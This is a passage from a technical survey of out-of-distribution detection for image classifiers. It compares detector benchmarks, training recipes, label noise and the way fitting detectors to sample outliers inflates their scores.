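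This shows that the scores respond to simple image statistics even without learned classes. It does not fully explain the results in trained networks, where the renditions look more OOD, not less. The argument that nothing can be in-distribution also doesn't fit ViM, which computes its principal subspace from ImageNet images whether or not the network has been trained.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

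If a detector should ignore style, the benchmark can include restyled images in the ID group. Zhang and colleagues do this in OpenOOD's full-spectrum evaluation. They add 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R and all of ImageNet-V2 to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet test images, and keep the OOD images the same.

The table compares AUROCs on a ResNet-50 before and after this change. The full-spectrum figures come from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and are averaged here over the same near-OOD and far-OOD datasets as the standard figures.

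| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 59.9% | 93.7% | 82.8% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 95.7% | 86.7% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 92.7% | 80.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 51.8% | 90.2% | 76.0% |
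| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 46.0% | 74.3% | 67.0% |

ASH detects far-OOD images much better than softmax confidence does, but it has no advantage on near-OOD images. None of the roughly 20 detectors in the 2026 comparison exceeded 63% on near-OOD images.

The detectors' AUROC on the added images alone is much lower than these averages. AUROC is an average over ID images, and the added images make up slightly more than half of the enlarged group (about 50,000 of 95,000). Softmax confidence's fall from 76.0% to 60.8% therefore implies a near-OOD AUROC of about 47% on the added images alone. The same calculation gives 35% for ViM. Both are close to the figures for ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD, although the outliers are different.

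Changes to training helped more than the choice of score. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort classes into broader groups, fell only from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD. In the full-spectrum test, training the network with AugMix's distorted images raised SHE, a score based on the feature vector, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result Zhang and colleagues found in that test.

### New classes or wrong answers

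A drawback of the full-spectrum rule is that a detector with a perfect score would accept all full-spectrum ID images, including the 45.6% that the ResNet-50 misclassified.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to this kind of test. They point out that researchers usually justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether a detector can separate two datasets. When the style of a known class changes, it is also subjective whether an image counts as an outlier, whereas the correct label shows whether the classifier made a mistake. They therefore argue for failure detection, in which a detector should reject every image that the classifier gets wrong. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts the same goal.

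The same detector can be rated differently under the two goals. In an invented example, a classifier has been trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and a higher detector score means that an image is more like the in-distribution (ID) data.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Score | New-class goal | Failure goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | Dog | 9 | Accept | Accept |
| Sketch of a dog | Cat | 3 | Accept | Reject |
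| Photograph of a rabbit | Cat | 5 | Reject | Reject |
| Sketch of a rabbit | Dog | 2 | Reject | Reject |

Under the new-class goal, the detector orders three of the four ID-OOD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. It misorders only the dog sketch and the rabbit photograph. Under the failure goal, its AUROC is 100%, because the only correctly classified image has the highest score. With a threshold of 6, a second detector that gave the dog sketch an 8 would judge all four images correctly under the new-class goal, but under the failure goal it would accept a misclassified image.

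Jaeger and colleagues recommend a metric called AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Images are accepted one at a time in order of score, and AURC is the average of the error rates among the accepted answers at each step. For the first detector above, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the AURC is 48%. No detector could do better here, since three of the four answers are wrong. AURC therefore also depends on the classifier's accuracy. This is deliberate, because some detectors change the classifier.

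In their experiments, softmax confidence was the best method overall. Yang and colleagues also found it best at failure detection in all five of their dataset comparisons. With ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-OOD as the new objects, softmax confidence scored 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%, although the maximum logit was 0.7 points better when the goal was to detect new classes. The breakdown below explains why the ranking reversed.

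| AUROC for separating | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID from OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified ID from OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified ID from misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

New-class AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, softmax gets 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2%, and the newer maximum logit gets 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4%. The maximum logit has the higher average only because it gives higher scores to images the classifier got wrong, which counts against it under the failure goal.

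The two goals therefore differ mainly in how they treat misclassified images of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving those images out of tests for new classes. That leaves only the first row, where softmax is slightly ahead. Softmax's advantage at catching ordinary mistakes also seems to hold beyond ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at catching them on both convolutional networks and transformers.

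The failure goal is better for an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers, because it doesn't count accepting a mistake as a success. The new-class goal is better for a system that collects unfamiliar objects so that people can label them and extend the classifier. Li and colleagues likewise urge researchers to choose deliberately between detecting changed images and classifying them well, and suggest that classifying them well would be more useful in many applications when the change is mild.

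Papers still use incompatible rules for what counts as OOD. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as OOD, whereas the full-spectrum rule counts them as in-distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counts medical and industrial images of known classes as OOD if they contain artefacts such as ink marks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of shift instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, because a noisy image may need denoising while a new object needs a different response.

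### Giving both groups the same change

Full-spectrum evaluation changes the style of the known objects but not the new ones, so known objects can look more unusual than new ones. In practice, fog or a poor camera would affect both. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore introduces ImageNet-FS-X, in which the OOD images match the style of the restyled ID images.

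*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 15 severe corruptions to ImageNet and to five outlier sets. The table gives average AUROCs on RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network.

| Detector | Clean images | Both groups corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% | 37.8% |
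| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance all fall well below chance. They compare images with clean training features, and a shift that affects both known and new images can reverse the order of the distances. Suppose the known images are centred at (0, 0) in feature space and the new ones at (4, 0). If a corruption moves both groups by (−5, 3), the known images are 5.8 from the old centre and the new ones only 3.2. The two groups are still four units apart, so a detector that adjusted for the shift could separate them. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, however, the same three detectors stayed above chance, at 59% to 65%.

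DART, the detector that the paper proposes, tries to follow the shift. It splits the first batch of test images by softmax confidence and averages the feature vectors in each half of the split. It then scores new images by their distances to the two averages:

S = 1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance to the average for images presumed known, and d₂ is the distance to the average for images presumed new. After each batch, DART reassigns the images and updates both averages. The full version combines scores from several layers because blur and noise damage different layers.

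The method needs a stream of images whose outliers have something in common. In the main tests, half of each batch was OOD and all the outliers came from one dataset. With a ResNet-50, mixing all five outlier sets lowered the AUROC to 68.1%.

DART may also be distinguishing images by their source more than by the objects they show. On corrupted images from Places, it had an AUROC of 93.0%, although *In or Out?* had found ImageNet objects in more than half of the Places images it checked. On corrupted images from ImageNet-O, which come from ImageNet's parent collection, DART reached only 66.6%, compared with 62.2% for softmax confidence. The shared source may not be the only reason for this low score, because ImageNet-O contains only images that fooled a classifier.

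## One architecture under 56 training recipes

When a detector works well on one classifier and badly on another, the cause could be the architecture, the training data or the training procedure. To isolate the training procedure, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures. More accurate networks did not reliably bring better detection, and some of the best detectors on the standard network did badly on other networks.

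The collection includes the original ResNet-50, 15 networks from adversarial training, 22 with special data augmentation, seven with contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, ten with modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy, and one whose spatial filters stayed random. The eight outlier sets are SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and NINCO's synthetic images. The researchers retuned the detectors' settings for every network, using separate ID and OOD images, so default settings that suit only the standard network can't explain the poor results on the others.

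### Accuracy and average detection

The standard network classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Among networks with accuracy up to that level, AUROC tends to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). About half of these networks were trained adversarially, on images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead them. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits. In one series, strengthening the pixel changes from zero to the maximum lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2% and the average AUROC over all detectors and outlier sets from about 89% to 74%.

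For networks more accurate than the standard one, the rank correlation is very weak, at −0.082. Squaring it gives 0.7%, roughly the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, compared with 14% for the rising part. The p-value is far below 0.001, but the calculation pools so many combinations of network, detector and outliers that even a tiny correlation counts as significant. It also treats results from the same network as independent, which they are not.

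Pooling also hides part of the decline, because results differ widely between detectors and between outlier sets. For the 26 networks above the standard accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and published average AUROC is about −0.54. Accuracy predicts almost nothing about a single result, but the most accurate recipes tend to have lower averages.

The recipe matters more than the accuracy it achieves, as these examples illustrate.

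| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Supervised contrastive training | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The first four networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by more than ten points. Supervised contrastive training helped nearest-neighbour detection on ImageNet in 2022, so its low average over 21 detectors doesn't mean that it makes every detector worse.

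### How regularisation changes logits and features

In ordinary training, the target for the correct class is 100%. The softmax can reach 100% only if the correct logit is infinitely far above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. Label smoothing takes part of that target, for example 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the correct one. With 1,000 classes, the ideal gap is then log(0.9001/0.0001), or 9.1.

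MixUp blends two training images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

For a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, the ideal gap between the dog and cat logits is only log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. All three techniques discourage the very large logits that many detectors use as evidence that an image is familiar.

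Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks: the standard one and one each trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the network's weights over time. They did not examine a network trained with label smoothing alone, so its separate effect remains unknown.

From the standard network through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, the feature vectors became shorter and varied less. MixUp also lowered the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the features really use:

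PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 2, while the cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 gives 100/82, or about 1.2. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero was more than 100 times that in the standard network.

The table gives FPR95 for ImageNet against iNaturalist. The study used OpenOOD's software, so these figures are probably the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

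| Detector | Standard | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

On the standard network, ReAct makes about half as many errors as the maximum logit, but on TorchVision 2 it makes more. ReAct relies on outliers producing isolated spikes in the features, which it clips. The new recipes gradually change that pattern, so clipping no longer mainly removes what makes outliers resemble the training data.

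Detectors that use distances or broader statistics of the features, such as nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, were steadier. GRAM computes how strongly pairs of features occur together throughout the network and checks whether the values fall outside the range seen for each class in the ID data. Across the recipes, GRAM's AUROC was on average 1.7 points lower than on the standard network. For fDBD, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the classifier's decision boundaries, the average drop was 2.2 points.

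SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best mean rank of the 21 detectors at 5.2, ahead of GRAM at 6.5, but its results varied much more than GRAM's. An operator who can test a detector on the actual network may do well with SCALE, but GRAM is safer without such a test. The results were similar on four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, where distance-based detectors were steady and activation-based ones were unreliable.

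### Outliers and misclassified images

A detector could appear to find outliers when it actually finds images that are hard for the classifier. To test this, Krumpl and colleagues computed separate AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images.

| AUROC for separating | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID from OOD | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
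| Misclassified ID from OOD | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctly classified ID from misclassified ID | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

Softmax confidence depends heavily on whether the classifier is right. GRAM doesn't depend on this at all, which helps in detecting new classes but makes it useless for catching ordinary mistakes. Averaged over all detectors and networks, the AUROC was about ten points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

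Detectors do more than identify misclassified images. On the standard network, all 21 did better than chance at separating misclassified in-distribution images from outliers. Across the study, results on correctly and incorrectly classified images were strongly correlated (0.87), so whatever helps with one group usually helps with the other. With MixUp and CutMix, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but overall detection got worse.

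### Why better classifiers seemed to detect better

Earlier studies had reported that accuracy and detection improve together, Sagar Vaze and colleagues in 2022 for unknown classes and Ido Galil and colleagues in 2023 for softmax confidence across many pretrained networks. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) offers an explanation for part of this pattern. Overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified images, weighted by accuracy, so it can fall just because the classifier makes more mistakes.

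Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on correctly classified images and 50% on misclassified ones. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the overall AUROC is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. If the classifier is only 60% accurate, the overall AUROC falls to 74% because more images are misclassified, even though the detector performs the same on each group.

The researchers tested how wrong training labels affect detection. They trained three architectures on 22 sets of labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and clothing photographs from shopping websites. Some labels were clean, some contained real annotation errors, and others contained artificial errors at the same rates. With three training runs each and two saved versions per run, this produced 396 classifiers, which they used to test 20 detectors on seven outlier sets. Even when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by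 more than five points.

Softmax confidence, which had the strongest correlation with accuracy, had a median AUROC of about 50% on misclassified images, however accurate the classifier was. Krumpl and colleagues found 67.7%, probably because their average includes digits and synthetic images. On ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers are photographs of objects, the corresponding figure was 54.7%.

The next table gives the best AUROC for four detectors with clean and with real noisy labels.

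| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing, clean | Clothing, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.3% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

Detectors that measure features hold up better, especially on clothing. But each figure comes from whichever of 18 networks had the best detection result, which inflates the scores of detectors whose performance varies. GRAM, for instance, did well on ResNet-18 but often scored below 50% on the other two architectures. The same selection may explain why Mahalanobis distance appears to benefit from wrong clothing labels.

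Mahalanobis distance worked better when its class means were computed from the large training set, despite its noisy labels, than from a smaller validation set with clean labels. An operator with unreliable labels therefore doesn't need to discard most of the reference set to get a clean one.

Misclassified images only partly explain the harm to detection, because the kind of label error mattered as well as the number. Accuracy was about the same whether the labels had real annotation errors or the same rate of errors spread evenly at random, but the random errors usually harmed detection more. Real errors concentrate on confusing classes and images, so a classifier can learn to be less confident on those. Random errors have no such pattern, so they make the classifier less confident on ID images in general.

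The studies conflict largely because they compared different networks. Label noise and strong adversarial training produce weak classifiers, so studies of them mostly cover the range where detection improves with accuracy. Vaze and Galil also varied the architecture, and a larger network can improve both accuracy and features. Krumpl and colleagues kept the network size fixed and included recipes that raise accuracy while compressing the features. In 2024, Hongjun Wang and colleagues found a negative relation between accuracy and detection on large datasets, but they covered a narrow selection of networks, some trained with sample outliers.

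Results from Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet classifiers fit this account. More accurate classifiers tended to detect outliers better, but they differed in architecture and pretraining data as well as in recipe. The four transformers trained only on ImageNet were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting outliers. This suggests that extra pretraining data matters more than architecture, though four networks are too few to be conclusive.

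### Predicting the right detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of outlier (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounts for 34.2%, the network alone for 9.7% and the detector alone for 7.1%. Another 21.1% comes from how particular detectors perform with particular networks. For example, the ranking of ReAct and the maximum logit reverses between the standard network and TorchVision 2.

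Near-OOD images are hard for almost every combination of network and detector, which hides some of this effect. Without those images, the combination accounts for about a third of the variation. Results often differed most between recipes on the digits and synthetic images, which look like the easiest outliers. These shares describe this collection, and the network could account for less of the variation in one with fewer extreme recipes.

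Neither a network's accuracy nor its calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, predicts how well a detector will suit it. Calibration error had a correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, mostly because of the adversarially trained networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, in the analysis they first released in November 2025 and later revised, predict their shortlists of detectors from eight measurements of neural collapse. One is the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them:

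Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, and C is the number of classes. Another metric measures how much the class means differ from the classifier's weights. The other six describe how even the lengths and angles of the class means and weights are.

The VGG-13 networks were trained in three ways: with an extra output that estimates confidence, with a loss that mixes in the true label when the network reports low confidence, and with an option to abstain for a fixed reward. The broad ranking of detectors was similar under all three, but with the abstention method, Mahalanobis distance joined the leading group for some far outliers. For each detector, a logistic regression fitted to the VGG-13 results uses the measurements to predict the chance that the detector is among the best. The shortlist for a new network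 contains every detector with a predicted chance of at least 50%.

Some of the learned rules make sense. The method favours CTM, which compares the direction of a feature vector with the class means, when those means line up with the classifier's weights, and fDBD when they don't. Other rules hardly use the measurements. NNGuide was on 64% of the ResNet-18 shortlists, but its predicted chance stayed within about three points of 50% for every network.

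The table compares these shortlists with random ones of the same size. Regret is the gap in AUGRC, a variant of AURC, between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available. The table gives it in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Networks | Near-OOD, predicted | Near-OOD, random | Far-OOD, predicted | Far-OOD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 0.93 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
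| ResNet-50, 16 ImageNet recipes | 0.30 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned ViT, small images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 3.43 | 1.03 |
| DINOv2 and CLIP with a new final layer | 4.32 | 1.84 | 8.08 | 1.28 |

The prediction transfers best to ResNet-18 and to the ResNet-50 recipes, which differ only in training. The far-OOD advantage on ResNet-50 could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In the bottom three rows, choosing at random works better than following the prediction.

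The method may fail because reconstruction-based detectors, which often lead on the fine-tuned transformers, seldom won on VGG-13, so it seldom recommends them. Still, DINOv2 and CLIP networks with similar measurements had similar detector rankings, with a correlation of 0.72, higher than in any of the VGG-13 groups. The measurements seem to be related to which detectors work well in each family, but the relation seems to differ between families.

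Training the method on transformers did not solve the problem. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used transformers from three datasets to predict detectors for a fourth, the average regret was 12.0, compared with 3.0 for the version trained on VGG-13. Most of the increase came from one dataset, for which the method recommended fewer than one detector on average.

To use the method on a single network, an operator would also need a collection of networks with the same architecture, because the method expresses each measurement relative to the average and spread across that collection.

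## Detectors fitted to sample outliers

Researchers use sample OOD images to set the constants or weights of many detectors, though they need none to predict a suitable detector from a network's features. If the sample images come from the same dataset as the test outliers, the result may not hold for other outliers. In one experiment, a fitted detector averaged an AUROC of 98.9% on 11 ImageNet classifiers when its fitting and test outliers came from the same dataset, and 91.7% when they came from different ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 94.5% and 74.7%.

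### Tuning in ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature T and pixel change ε by testing ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on held-out images from each OOD dataset and keeping the combination with the lowest FPR95. The detector's settings could therefore differ for each OOD dataset. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε was 0.0018 for resized LSUN scenes and 0.0038 for cropped ones. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) proposed a way to choose ε without OOD images.

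Liang and colleagues also tested whether constants chosen on one dataset work on another. The table gives some of their FPR95 results for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on cropped TinyImageNet | ODIN, tuned on cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
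| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |

The researchers concluded that the choice of tuning images for ODIN appears to be unimportant. ODIN beat softmax by a wide margin in every comparison, but tuning it on cropped LSUN scenes about doubled its errors on resized images.

The original Mahalanobis detector has more parameters to fit, because it weights each layer's distance separately. Lee and colleagues chose these weights by logistic regression. They criticised ODIN for tuning on OOD images, which are often unavailable in advance, and reported that their own detector performed as well when they tuned it on ID data alone.

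Tuning on outliers also doesn't settle whether Mahalanobis distance or ODIN is the better detector. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned both on OOD images, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 11 of the 16 dataset pairs with all the training data and on six with a tenth of it. Without tuning, it beat ODIN on 12 and three pairs, respectively.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter test with three datasets. It sets the detector's constants and threshold using ID images and one outlier dataset, then tests the detector on ID images and a different outlier dataset. They ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and compared the results with those from the usual two-dataset test.

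One of the methods was an ordinary neural network trained to tell the ID images from the first outlier dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the test images were outliers. Testing with only two datasets generally overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

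Some of these losses may come from the threshold. A score can correctly rank images from a new outlier dataset against ID images and still have low accuracy because the threshold was chosen for the old outliers. This problem doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, and an operator can avoid it by setting the threshold on ID images alone.

A detector with nothing to tune should do relatively well in the three-dataset test. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that its detector beat existing methods on this test but was only comparable to them on the conventional one, where the other methods had used OOD samples for tuning.

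### Fitting to the same dataset or to other datasets

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a fitted detector's AUROC depends on the dataset that supplied its outliers. They cut the ID evaluation images and every OOD dataset in half, and used the first halves for fitting and the second halves for testing. They then compared two protocols:

- Under the within protocol, the detector fits its weights to ID images and the first half of one OOD dataset. The test uses the second half of the same dataset.
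- Under the hold-out protocol, the test images are the same, but the outliers for fitting come from the first halves of all the other OOD datasets.

The inflation is the AUROC under the first protocol minus the AUROC under the second, averaged over the OOD datasets. Lee and Kang measured it on 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and on six architectures trained on CIFAR-100 with six OOD datasets.

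Their most heavily inflated detectors work on whitened features. If ĥ is the unit-length feature vector and Σ the shared covariance within classes, the whitened vector is

z = Σ^(−1/2) ĥ

In these coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance. A linear detector computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z, with the weights chosen to separate the ID images from the sample outliers. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large.

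The table compares this detector with smaller fitted detectors. The 13 statistics include the distance to the nearest class, the variance of the class distances and the energy. VarRatio is a score that requires no fitting.

| Detector | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 0 | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
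| Nearest distance and variance | 1 | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear, 13 statistics | 13 | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Neural network, 13 statistics | about 140,000 | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear, whitened features | one per feature | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit to whitened features improves on VarRatio by 9.8 points under the within protocol and 2.5 points under the hold-out protocol, so about a quarter of the gain carries over to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector is 6.1 points worse than VarRatio on datasets it was not fitted to.

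The difference is larger at the usual threshold. On ImageNet, the linear detector's FPR95 rises from 5.0% under the within protocol to 35.3% under the hold-out protocol, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

### What the fitted weights respond to

Testing on the second half of a dataset shows that the detector has not just memorised the first half. But the two halves are similar. The pictures in Textures all show surface patterns, for example, so weights that respond to patterns will work on both halves but may not help much in detecting the plants in iNaturalist.

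Lee and Kang call what the detector picks up "dataset identity". This can include the objects and the style of the pictures, because both halves of a dataset usually show the same kinds of objects. A detector that learned to recognise the fur seals in NINCO would have an inflated score even if it ignored every difference in photography. The within protocol may be the more relevant test for an operator who knows which outliers to expect, such as a factory with one common contaminant.

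The researchers fitted linear detectors to an image's distances from all the class means to find out which information causes the inflation. One version kept the distances in a fixed class order, and the other sorted them from smallest to largest. Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and that a fox image has distances of 9, 4 and 20 from their means, while a van image has 20, 9 and 4. A detector fitted to foxes with unsorted distances can learn that images near dogs and fairly near cats are outliers, which doesn't help with vans. After sorting, both images have distances of 4, 9 and 20, so whatever the detector learns from foxes applies equally to vans.

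| Distances | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05% | 88.94% | 86.85% | 80.02% |
| Unsorted | 98.44% | 90.11% | 92.95% | 76.12% |

The unsorted version had the larger inflation on all 17 networks. Both versions have the same number of weights and contain the same distances, so the difference must arise because only the unsorted version preserves which distance belongs to which class. The unsorted version still did slightly better on ImageNet under the hold-out protocol, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers fixed the strength of the penalty in advance.

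The number of weights mattered much less. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit to the 13 statistics with larger and larger neural networks, increasing the number of weights from 13 to about 540,000. The AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% under the within protocol and fell from 90.2% to 89.8% under the hold-out protocol.

### Two outlier sets in different directions

A two-dimensional example shows how the inflation arises. Suppose the whitened ID images are centred at (0, 0), outlier set A at (3, 0) and outlier set B at (1.8, 2.4), so both outlier sets are 3 units from the ID centre. All three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

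A linear detector fitted to A scores images by how far they lie in the direction of A. In that direction, the centre of A is 3 standard deviations from the ID centre, which gives an AUROC of 98.3%. A detector fitted to B uses the direction of B, in which the centre of A is only 1.8 standard deviations away, so its AUROC on A is 89.8%. The example is symmetric, so the figures are the same with A and B swapped.

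A detector that uses only the distance from (0, 0) needs no outliers and has an AUROC of 94.7% on both sets. It is worse than the fitted detector on the set used for fitting, but better on the other. The difference would be larger on a third outlier set at (−3, 0), where the distance would still give 94.7% but the detector fitted to A would give 1.7%, because it treats that whole side as clearly in-distribution.

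Lee and Kang derive a general formula for linear detectors. If Δ is the offset from the ID mean to the mean of the tested outliers, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average offset of the outliers used for fitting, then the loss of separation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

In the example, cos θ is 0.6, so the loss is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 standard deviations. The formula assumes that ID images and outliers have the same covariance. Even so, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation across 274 combinations of ImageNet classifier and detector input. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that omit class identity and 0.42 for inputs that include it.

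Lee and Kang suggest using the formula to find out which detectors will be inflated without running the hold-out test. But calculating the angle requires at least two outlier sets, so the formula doesn't help an operator who has just one. It also doesn't explain why real outlier sets lie in different directions.

### One tuned constant, or none

Fitting a single constant on OpenOOD's validation datasets, as benchmarks normally do, did not inflate MahaVar's scores. The constant, α, is the weight MahaVar gives to the variance of the class distances. The average AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.41% and 80.73% when α was chosen only on datasets other than the one being tested.

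The validation datasets are also among the test datasets, so the comparison is not completely clean. More importantly, the constant gains very little over VarRatio, which combines the same two quantities without one:

S(x) = log minₖ dₖ(x) − log Varₖ[dₖ(x)]

Here dₖ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k, computed from features scaled to unit length, and a higher score marks an outlier. The two images in the MahaVar example both have a smallest distance of 2, but their variances are 12 and 0.75. Their scores are therefore log(2/12) = −1.79 and log(2/0.75) = 0.98, so the second image again looks more like an outlier.

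Because the score uses logarithms, the scale of the distances doesn't affect how it ranks images. Doubling every distance quadruples the variance and lowers every score by log 2, which leaves the ranking unchanged. MahaVar's constant, α, does have to change with the scale. On two ResNet-50s that differed only in their training recipe, the best values of α were 0.076 and 0.007.

VarRatio had an average AUROC of 89.1% over the 11 ImageNet classifiers, compared with 87.3% for Mahalanobis++, 85.5% for ViM and 82.0% for softmax confidence. Most of its lead over Mahalanobis++ came from three convolutional networks, and its average lead on the other eight classifiers was 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, VarRatio was worse than softmax confidence (76.5% against 78.1%).

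VarRatio also depends partly on the benchmark. It builds on MahaVar, whose variance term had already been tested on the same ImageNet outliers. Choosing a formula after seeing which ones work on a benchmark is a mild form of tuning, and the hold-out protocol doesn't remove it.

Other detectors may be more sensitive to the choice of tuning data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD. The resulting FPR95 varied enough to change the detectors' ranking.

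### Outlier exposure and held-out classes

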